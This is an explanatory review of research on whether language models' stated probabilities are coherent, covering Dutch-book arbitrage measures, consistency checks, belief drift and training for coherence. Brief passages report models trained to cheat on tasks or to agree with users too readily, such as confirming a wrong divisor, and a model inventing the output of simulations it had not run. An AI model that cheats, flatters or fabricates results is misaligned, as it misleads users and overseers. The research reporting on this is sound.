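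Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice with the options reversed, for example $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and counted a changed answer as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble and never switch back. For independence, they checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 also preferred a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, when both gambles paid $10 otherwise.

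Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. But the continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximize money, so they tested how well a model could pursue a given goal. The completeness and transitivity questions often didn't specify a goal, but they allowed "Indifferent" as an answer and didn't check whether the model was still indifferent after one option was slightly improved. A model with a preferential gap could therefore pass.

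A separate experiment by Tak and colleagues suggests an easier way to exploit the models. They asked each model the most it would pay for an item such as a mug, and the least it would accept to sell one it already owned. People usually want more to sell an item than they would pay for it, but every model tested gave a lower selling price than buying price on average. If a model would pay $8 for a mug and sell it for $6, a trader could sell it a mug, buy the mug back, and keep $2 each time. The questions were hypothetical and asked separately, so a model that saw both prices together might well correct them.

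## Measuring exploitability in language models' forecasts

A bookmaker can treat each probability a language model gives as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Researchers can therefore look for a Dutch book among a model's forecasts without waiting to see how the events turn out. Recent studies also calculate how much a bookmaker could earn from the best one.

### The largest guaranteed profit

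The *arbitrage profit* against a set of probabilities is the largest gain per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee. The stake here is the face value of all the tickets he buys or sells. Without a limit on it, he could double his profit by doubling every bet. Suppose a model gives event i the probability pᵢ, and the bookmaker buys bᵢ tickets on it, where a negative number means a sale. The arbitrage profit is

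max over b of [min over w of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where w ranges over the possible outcomes and wᵢ is 1 if event i happens in outcome w and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker chooses the stakes that make his worst result as good as possible. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly. Against the trading program with two 51-cent prices, he sells half a ticket on rain and half on no rain, and makes 1 cent. The book on the football match made 10 cents from three tickets, so its arbitrage profit is 3.3 cents.

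The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, if distance means the largest gap on any single event:

min over coherent q of [max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ|].

To see why, imagine an opponent who chooses a probability distribution over the outcomes to minimize the bookmaker's average gain. If the opponent chooses first, the distribution gives each event a coherent probability qᵢ, and the bookmaker does best to put his whole dollar on the event where qᵢ and pᵢ differ most. His average gain is that gap, so the opponent chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the bookmaker can guarantee the same amount if he chooses first.

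*Dutch Books for Language Models*, by Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return. The model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either, although the first two add up to 0.7833. If a ticket pays $1 when the return falls in its range, a bookmaker can buy a third of a ticket on each separate range for about 26.1 cents in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for about 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so he keeps 1.1 cents. The nearest coherent forecast raises the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowers the third by 0.011, giving 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806 (the small mismatch is due to rounding).

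In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) traces the measurement of degrees of incoherence to Schervish and colleagues, who in 2002 studied guaranteed losses relative to the size of the bets. He credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with showing that such measures coincide with measures of distance. The result depends on how the stakes are limited. De Finetti's geometrical proof used straight-line distance, which adds up the errors on all the events, whereas the arbitrage profit depends only on the largest unavoidable error.

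The calculation is quick when there are few possible outcomes, but 30 unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion. Dragonevskiy suggests allowing only books with a few tickets each, which a computer can check in polynomial time, but such checks can miss a lot. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes any test that compares an event with its negation. But if the questions include four ranges of which exactly one must occur, the forecaster's probabilities for them add up to 200%, and a bookmaker can make 25 cents per dollar of the tickets' face value.

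### Fifteen models and one hundred forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Choosing one, two or three of these ranges gave 14 possible events for each stock. They asked each question in a new session, as if it came from a different user, and required answers to four decimal places.

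They tested these models:

- from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra;
- from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5, and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5;
- Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2.

The results come from a slightly earlier generation of models. By December 2026, Anthropic had followed Fable 5 and the three Opus models with Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI had followed GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released Gemini 4.

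The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average would make them coherent, while Mistral's would need changes of up to 20 points. Rounding to four decimal places could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's profit varied across the 100 stock-days, from below 0.001 on 52 of them to at least 0.01 on 6.

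The models differed much less in accuracy. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Andrews and Sarkar could reliably distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by arbitrage profit, but only 32 by accuracy. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because an incoherent forecast always has a larger total squared error than the nearest coherent one.

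The ranking compares models under their providers' default reasoning settings and might change with different settings or prompts. It also doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, is generally a better reasoner than the newer models. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed experiments partly because an early trial on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent. It received 345,500 of the study's 365,100 queries.

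### Linked questions and stray remarks

In those experiments, the arbitrage profit depended on which questions the model was asked. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once, adding questions about joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply, raised the profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never reduce the profit, because the bookmaker can ignore the new tickets. They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock's range and four about combinations of the two stocks' ranges. In the linked sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In the other sets, each combination belonged to a different event. The profit was 0.001 higher in the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002. Because the linked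 sets contain an extra equation that the model's answers can violate, this is evidence that its answers do violate such equations, not that linked questions confuse it.

In another experiment, each prompt included one of seven short notes from the person asking. Most of the notes, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the person's phone battery was at 70%, made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest effects came from an expression of optimism and the remark "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Some notes increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

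The 70% remark may have its effect by pulling every answer toward 70%. If a model moves each answer a tenth of the way there, coherent answers of 50% for an event and 50% for its negation both become 52%, and a bookmaker can make 2 cents per dollar from the pair. A person's hunch might be weak evidence that an event will happen, but it cannot also be evidence that the event won't happen.

Giving the model useful information did not reliably make its forecasts more coherent. Showing it how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count those frequencies itself and use them as starting estimates made them much less coherent. Naming the company increased arbitrage profit slightly, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. The profit was also higher, at 0.007 to 0.008, for forecasts about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead,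 which nobody can score for accuracy yet.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt was by far the most effective remedy, and reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only slightly, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Its incoherence therefore came mostly from stable differences between its answers to different questions rather than from random noise.

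Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast on questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They tested three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, on 30 groups of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the groups contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma. These figures measure how often a Dutch book existed, not how much it would earn, so they can't be compared with the arbitrage profits for stock returns.

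Smaller models also give different answers when only the format of the question changes. Dragonevskiy tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their answers were close to coherent within one format. But a bookmaker could make up to 15 cents per dollar by trading between formats, or between a statement and its negation.

It is debatable whether a model's answers in separate chats have to be consistent. The chats use the same weights, but neither has access to the other, which makes them a little like the couple who disagree about rain. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster and a model playing an economist should agree. This is a sensible condition for a test, but it doesn't excuse a model that changes its forecast because of an irrelevant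 detail, such as someone having had coffee. A company that sells forecasts to many customers also has a practical reason to want consistency across chats, since its customers can compare answers.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The earliest tests of this kind used a few simple rules. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave inconsistent forecasts for events and their negations. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that Fluri and colleagues also found that larger models broke some logical rules less often but updated on evidence no more consistently. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic incoherence in several families of models, though Filbry and colleagues point out that they tested only artificial cases with two events.

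Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put ten such rules on a common scale. They imagine that the model's probabilities are the opening prices of an automated market. A trader may move a price from f to p, and later receives ln p − ln f if the event happens or ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Their measure is the largest total that the trader can guarantee. If the model gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b, this is

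−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues counted any violation of at least 0.01 as a failure. The trading program's prices of 0.51 and 0.51 would pass, because their violation is only 0.0004.

This measure penalizes inconsistency more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 allow the same arbitrage profit as 0.5 and 0.6, 5 cents per dollar staked, because changing both numbers by 0.05 makes either pair consistent. On the logarithmic scale, the first pair scores 0.057, more than five times as much as the second. That suits forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 6% matters more than the difference between 50% and 55%.

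The test questions were 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined them into groups of logically related questions, and a model then checked the logic. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, all now several generations old. The table shows some of the failure rates for o1-mini, and the correlation across all the forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

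| Rule | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "P and Q" fits with P and Q | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
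| All ten rules together | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, while the negation rule's correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam and got 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules. With so few forecasters, these differences are weak evidence that consistency measures anything beyond general ability.

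A better test is to make one model more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. One experiment used a program that had GPT-4o-mini answer a question and related ones, found the coherent prices a trader would choose, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. The correction made answers more consistent on the rules it used, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

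The theorem that a coherent forecast can always beat an incoherent one concerns the total error over all the related questions, so a correction can still raise the error on the one question a user cares about. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.3, and we correct these to 0.8 and 0.2. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the error on the rain question rises from 0.01 to 0.04. Whether corrections help on every question depends on how the model's errors are distributed across the questions.

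### Predictable changes of mind

The studies discussed so far compared answers to different questions. A model can also change its answer to the same question as it writes or reads more text. If those changes are predictable on average, they violate van Fraassen's reflection principle, and a bookmaker can profit from them.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's probabilities drift when it answers the same multiple-choice question again and again in one long output. They could read the model's exact probability for each option before every answer. The model's own random answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not move in any particular direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the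 model had given independently removed most of the shift.

The settled probabilities are not necessarily the model's better judgment. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when its choice was taken from the repeated answers with no starting answers supplied. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78%, so the unusual request may have caused much of the drop. Greater stability did not always improve calibration. The experiments covered only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

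He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied changes during reasoning. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, debatable opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the proposition. They then fitted the line

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

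If changes in belief are unpredictable, M should be zero. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt in which a model reasoned on its own, so beliefs that started high tended to rise relative to those that started low. For the Reddit opinions, M averaged about 0.10 per step. The gap between a belief that started at 80% and one that started at 20% would therefore widen by about 6 percentage points in one step. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

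On the forecasting questions, setups with a larger M also had worse Brier scores. The same link did not appear for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. The measurements are also imperfect because they come from a reader's impression of the text. A model whose belief is already settled may write cautiously at first and more definitely later, which would produce a positive M without any change of belief. Random errors in reading the starting belief would make M too low.

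A new study by Filbry and colleagues provides a cleaner test, because the right answers can be calculated. They invented eight classes of protein and told a model the probability of every experimental result for each class. The model chose up to six experiments, one at a time, and updated its probabilities after each. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a program that used Bayes' rule. Three of the models could also reason before answering, and they came close to the exact answers when they did. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the output of simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right answers once it could run code. Poor updating clearly hurts performance on this task because it leaves the model with the wrong probabilities, but a model can end up with the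 wrong probabilities even if they are coherent at every stage.

### What incoherence costs in use

The profits in these studies are hypothetical. Andrews and Sarkar say that the forecasts are not tradable and that their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. To collect the profits, a bookmaker would need someone to buy and sell at exactly the model's probabilities and keep those prices fixed until he had asked the model all his questions.

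A company that traded on a model's forecasts would normally sell at a higher price than it paid, like Walley's agents with two prices. The arbitrage profit shows how far apart the two prices must be to rule out a Dutch book. With a profit of 0.002, the company can buy at 0.2 cents below the model's probability and sell at 0.2 cents above it, because the nearest coherent probabilities are within that distance. With Mistral's average profit, it would need about 20 cents on each side, and few customers would trade on such terms. For GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary trading margin would usually be wide enough to prevent a Dutch book based on the incoherence found in the basic test, but it would have to be wider if customers could add remarks to the prompt.

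People who never trade can still lose by combining inconsistent answers. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems that send parts of a question to different models. In one case, four specialist models each estimated the chance that the largest IPO of an American AI startup in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the estimates added up to 250%.

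To measure the effect of incoherence on betting, Kotawala randomly assigned related questions to four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model's own answers were coherent, so any incoherence came from combining answers from different models. One imaginary bettor divided a budget among the possible results in proportion to the combined probabilities. A second bettor did the same after replacing those probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Over 1,770 resolved bets, this correction reduced the average Brier score by 0.018. On the bets with exactly one winning result, it raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. The gain was largest in the most incoherent quarter of cases, and there was no measurable gain in the least incoherent half.

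This is the most direct evidence that incoherence costs money, but the figure depends on the betting rule. When Kotawala used rules that correct incoherent probabilities before betting, the gain fell to 0.006. Even the first bettor removes part of the incoherence by dividing the budget in proportion to the probabilities. If the only two possible results have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, that bettor stakes 75% of the budget on the favorite, while a bettor who corrects the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 stakes 80%. The second bettor does better if the favorite wins and worse if it loses. The 12% therefore partly reflects how often favorites won, and a bookmaker could not have guaranteed that loss in advance.

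Kotawala repeated the test with four stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, using sets of questions in which exactly one answer had to be true. The average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the sets were still incoherent. The correction again improved the Brier score. It also raised the average log payoff by 0.107, but with only 162 bets, the margin of error was too wide to rule out a loss.

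It would be hard to tell from real trading results whether a model's forecasts are exploitable. A trading agent's profit depends on its timing, the size of its bets and its appetite for risk as well as on its forecasts (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, *Foresight Arena*, 2026). An agent could lose money by betting too much even if its probabilities are coherent, or make money with incoherent ones because nobody traded against its inconsistent prices. A model may also act on something other than the probabilities it states, so *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests separately whether those probabilities are coherent and whether they match the model's decisions. If they don't match, the model's user may lose nothing to a Dutch book against the stated probabilities, and may lose money even when those probabilities are coherent.

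## Training models to be coherent, and whether their answers are beliefs

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews proposes using the bookmaker's guaranteed profit to train language models as well as to test them. Most training methods need a correct answer or a rating for each response, but a search for Dutch books needs neither.

### One training step

First, a program divides the possible outcomes into cases, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain in Boston tomorrow. It then writes questions about combinations of these cases, so the relations between the questions are known. Suppose the model answers each question in a separate session and gives light rain a probability of 0.30, heavy rain 0.20, and rain of either kind 0.62. The first two add up to 0.50, so the third is 0.12 too high.

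Next, a linear program finds the best book. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on light rain and a third on heavy rain, and sells a third of a ticket on either kind of rain. He pays 16.7 cents and takes in 20.7, and the payouts cancel, so he gains 4 cents whatever the weather and the penalty is 0.04. Because each stake is a third of a ticket, raising either of the first two answers by 0.03, or lowering the third by 0.03, cuts the penalty by 0.01, as long as this remains the best book. Moving all three by 0.04 in these directions gives 0.34, 0.24 and 0.58, which are coherent.

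The last step is to adjust the model's weights. Andrews doesn't specify a training algorithm, but the penalty fits a broader proposal. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on how their answers fit together, instead of scoring each answer alone. One of their methods adds a consistency term to the usual training objective. With Andrews's penalty, this would be

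objective = usual score − λ × guaranteed profit,

where the usual score rewards qualities such as accuracy, and λ determines how heavily incoherence counts. Since the model writes its probabilities as text, a developer would probably use reinforcement learning. The model would answer the same set of questions several times, and training would make the higher-scoring sets of answers more likely. *Dutch Books for Language Models* suggests using the linear program as a reward in this way, because an exact calculation may be less noisy than the judgment of a learned reward model.

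Andrews also recommends describing the same events in several ways and penalizing the model when its answers disagree. A second model could look for questions on which the first is likely to contradict itself.

### What a zero penalty shows

If the penalty is zero, some probability distribution matches the model's answers exactly, so those answers would pass any other test of coherence. A model checked against a list of separate rules may satisfy all of them and still break one that was left off the list.

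The guarantee covers only the questions the model has answered. After the correction to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.58, a coherent model must give no rain a probability of 0.42. If its next answer gives no rain 0.50, the larger set of answers is incoherent.

A model can also get a zero penalty without knowing anything about the weather. It could divide the number of cases in which an event happens by the total number of cases. If it rains in two of three cases, the model would give rain a probability of 2/3, and if the only cases are "rain" and "no rain", it would give 1/2. Each set of answers is coherent, so the penalty would rise above zero only if it compared answers across the two sets. A model could also be certain that a dangerous drug is safe and give coherent answers to every related question. Andrews therefore treats the penalty as an addition to other training signals.

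Pres and colleagues warn about a similar failure, in which a model avoids contradicting itself by giving overcautious and unhelpful answers. They suggest either training for consistency and helpfulness together, or adding consistency training later while limiting how much it changes the model's behavior.

### Forecasting practice without a coherence penalty

A developer can also reward accurate forecasts and see whether coherence improves. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used language models to write roughly 52,000 questions from news articles, such as which US state would be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. They added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

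For each news question, the model named its best answer and gave a probability q that it was right. A right answer earned 1 + 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earned −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p + 2pq − q²,

which is highest when q equals p, as under any proper scoring rule.

The extra 1 for a right answer discouraged the model from answering "Unknown" instead of guessing. Without it, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, and the trained model answered "Unknown" and gave a probability near zero in about 40% of cases. With the extra 1, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

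Chandak and colleagues then tested the model against the ten consistency rules of Paleka and colleagues, using questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average violation for some of the rules, measured by the gain a trader could guarantee on the logarithmic scale.

| Rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" fits with P and Q | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 0.030 | 0.020 |
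| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average of all ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average fell by 15%. The paper's main text says 44%, but its results for the separate rules don't support that figure. A second measure of inconsistency fell by only 4%. Results on the negation rule got 46% worse, and without that rule the average would have fallen by 25%. One possible reason is that nearly all the training questions asked for a name or a place, so the model had little practice in judging whether a stated event would happen.

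In principle, training on outcomes could remove incoherence completely. If a model gave every event its correct probability given the same information, all its answers would fit one distribution. But outcome training scores each question separately, so it does not directly train an imperfect model to make its errors on related questions consistent, as a coherence penalty would. Nobody in this literature reports training a model on Andrews's full penalty. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call even training against violations of single rules "unexplored".

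Some evidence suggests that narrower kinds of consistency training work. Andrews reports that Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models more coherent by training them on their own output, in experiments with synthetic data. Kim and colleagues, who had measured how a model's probabilities drift over repeated answers, reduced the drift by fine-tuning the model to be consistent.

### Correcting the answers instead

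A company can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answers before anyone sees them. In the Boston example, it would publish 0.34, 0.24 and 0.58. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) show in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* that a bookmaker can exploit language models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences, and they propose processing the models' outputs to remove these weaknesses.

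Correction takes fewer resources than training, and it can't damage the model's other abilities because it leaves the model unchanged. But a customer who asks the model directly about light rain will still get 0.30, and the software has to know which questions belong together and have answers to all of them. Training could make separate answers agree even when no software compares them, though nobody has yet shown how well this would carry over to new subjects. A developer could also combine the two methods by using the corrected answers as training targets.

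### Consistency that makes a fault worse

Consistency training can also strengthen bad behavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods use a model's own outputs or internal activity to make it behave consistently across similar prompts or repeated samples. None of them is designed to make a model's probabilities coherent.

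One method gives a model the same prompt with and without a misleading cue, and trains its internal activity with the cue to match its activity without it. This reduced the rate of cheating by an average of 55 percentage points in models that had learned to cheat on tasks. But when models had learned to agree with users too readily, the training made this tendency worse by 19 points. These models would confirm, for example, that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

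Africa and Mani explain that these models often agreed too readily even without the cue, so the training copied the fault it was meant to remove. They suggest that, in general, consistency training removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. Across all the methods, the training made excessive agreement about 20 points more common in base versions of Llama 3.1, but had almost no average effect in versions already trained on human feedback.

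A coherence penalty might have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3. Changing the second answer to 0.1 removes the penalty, and so does changing the first to 0.7. The penalty doesn't favor either correction, so if the false belief is harder to change, training may instead lower the probability the model gives to the negation, which is true. Rewarding accuracy at the same time would help where someone knows the right answer.

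### Stated probabilities and choices

Even if training succeeds, it may change only what a model says. *Dutch Books for Language Models* cautions that coherence is a property of responses, which may not correspond to "true" beliefs. A model might state one probability, act on another, and encode a third in its internal activity.

Matta and colleagues show that how coherent and accurate a model's probabilities appear depends heavily on how they are measured. They asked a Qwen model 1,500 factual questions, 16 times each. When they asked how likely each of its answers was to be right, it usually gave a probability close to 1. The probabilities for different answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. They also measured how often the model gave each answer. These frequencies add up to 1 automatically, and they matched the model's accuracy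 much better.

But frequencies are not necessarily beliefs either. A model that is 60% confident in one answer may sensibly give that answer every time. The frequencies also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that incoherent frequencies may mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the frequencies don't reflect its beliefs.

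One of their tests can also count coherent answers as incoherent. They asked the model questions that take two steps to answer, such as where a film's director was born. In 31% of cases, it was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step after they had told it the answer to the first. They count all these cases as incoherent. But suppose an agent is 90% sure that the director was Anna, who it knows was born in France. The only other candidate is Bea, and the agent is 50% confident in its best guess about her birthplace. It is at least 90% confident that the director was born in France, but if it learns that the director was Bea, its confidence in its best answer should fall to 50%. The 31% may therefore include many coherent answers.

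A better way to find the probabilities that guide a model's choices is to let it spend money. Andrews suggests a test based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito (2015). The experimenter has the model divide a budget between tickets on different outcomes, then repeats this at different prices. The theorem gives the conditions under which one set of probabilities and one way of valuing money could explain all the choices, provided that each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the last.

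For example, suppose rain tickets cost 60 cents and no-rain tickets cost 40, and the model buys more of the rain tickets. This makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least 60% likely. If the prices then switch and it buys more no-rain tickets, that makes sense only if it thinks rain is at most 40% likely. No single belief explains both choices. If it makes only the first choice but says that rain is 30% likely, its choices may be consistent, but they don't follow from its stated probability.

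Andrews knows of no test of this kind on a language model. Andrews does cite a different kind of experiment, in which Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for probabilities during decision tasks and found that those probabilities did not fully explain the models' choices. Penalizing incoherence in the stated probabilities alone would do nothing to close this gap, and might widen it if the model learned to produce coherent forecasts that did not influence its decisions.

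### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to bypass the model's statements in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They used a *probe*, a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into a number. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a probe whose numbers p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions made

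(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible. The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, like coherent credences in a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The method used no correct answers to find the probe, yet across six models and ten sets of questions, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

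Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many other features meet the same condition. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about whether a film review was positive. A probe can give "positive" a 1 and "negative" a 0 when the word is "banana", and the reverse when it is "shed". The two numbers always add up to 1, so the probe gets a perfect score regardless of the review. The method often found this kind of probe. They also proved that the formula can't distinguish knowledge from any other feature that divides the questions into two groups.

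Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more before treating something inside a model as a belief. They propose four standards:

- *Accuracy*: it should generally match the truth on subjects the model knows about.
- *Coherence*: its values for logically related statements should fit together.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
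- *Use*: the model should rely on it when it produces answers or makes choices.

The banana probe passes the coherence test on each pair but is right about the reviews only by chance. Uniformity is stricter than Andrews's test, which checks each role separately and so lets a model give the same event different probabilities in different roles.

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal feature by changing the feature and observing what the model does. Suppose they find a feature that seems to encode the chance of rain, and they increase it. If the model then gives rain a higher probability and also pays more for tickets that pay out if it rains, the feature is a good candidate for a belief about rain. If only the stated probability rises, the feature may affect how the model reports forecasts but not how it bets.
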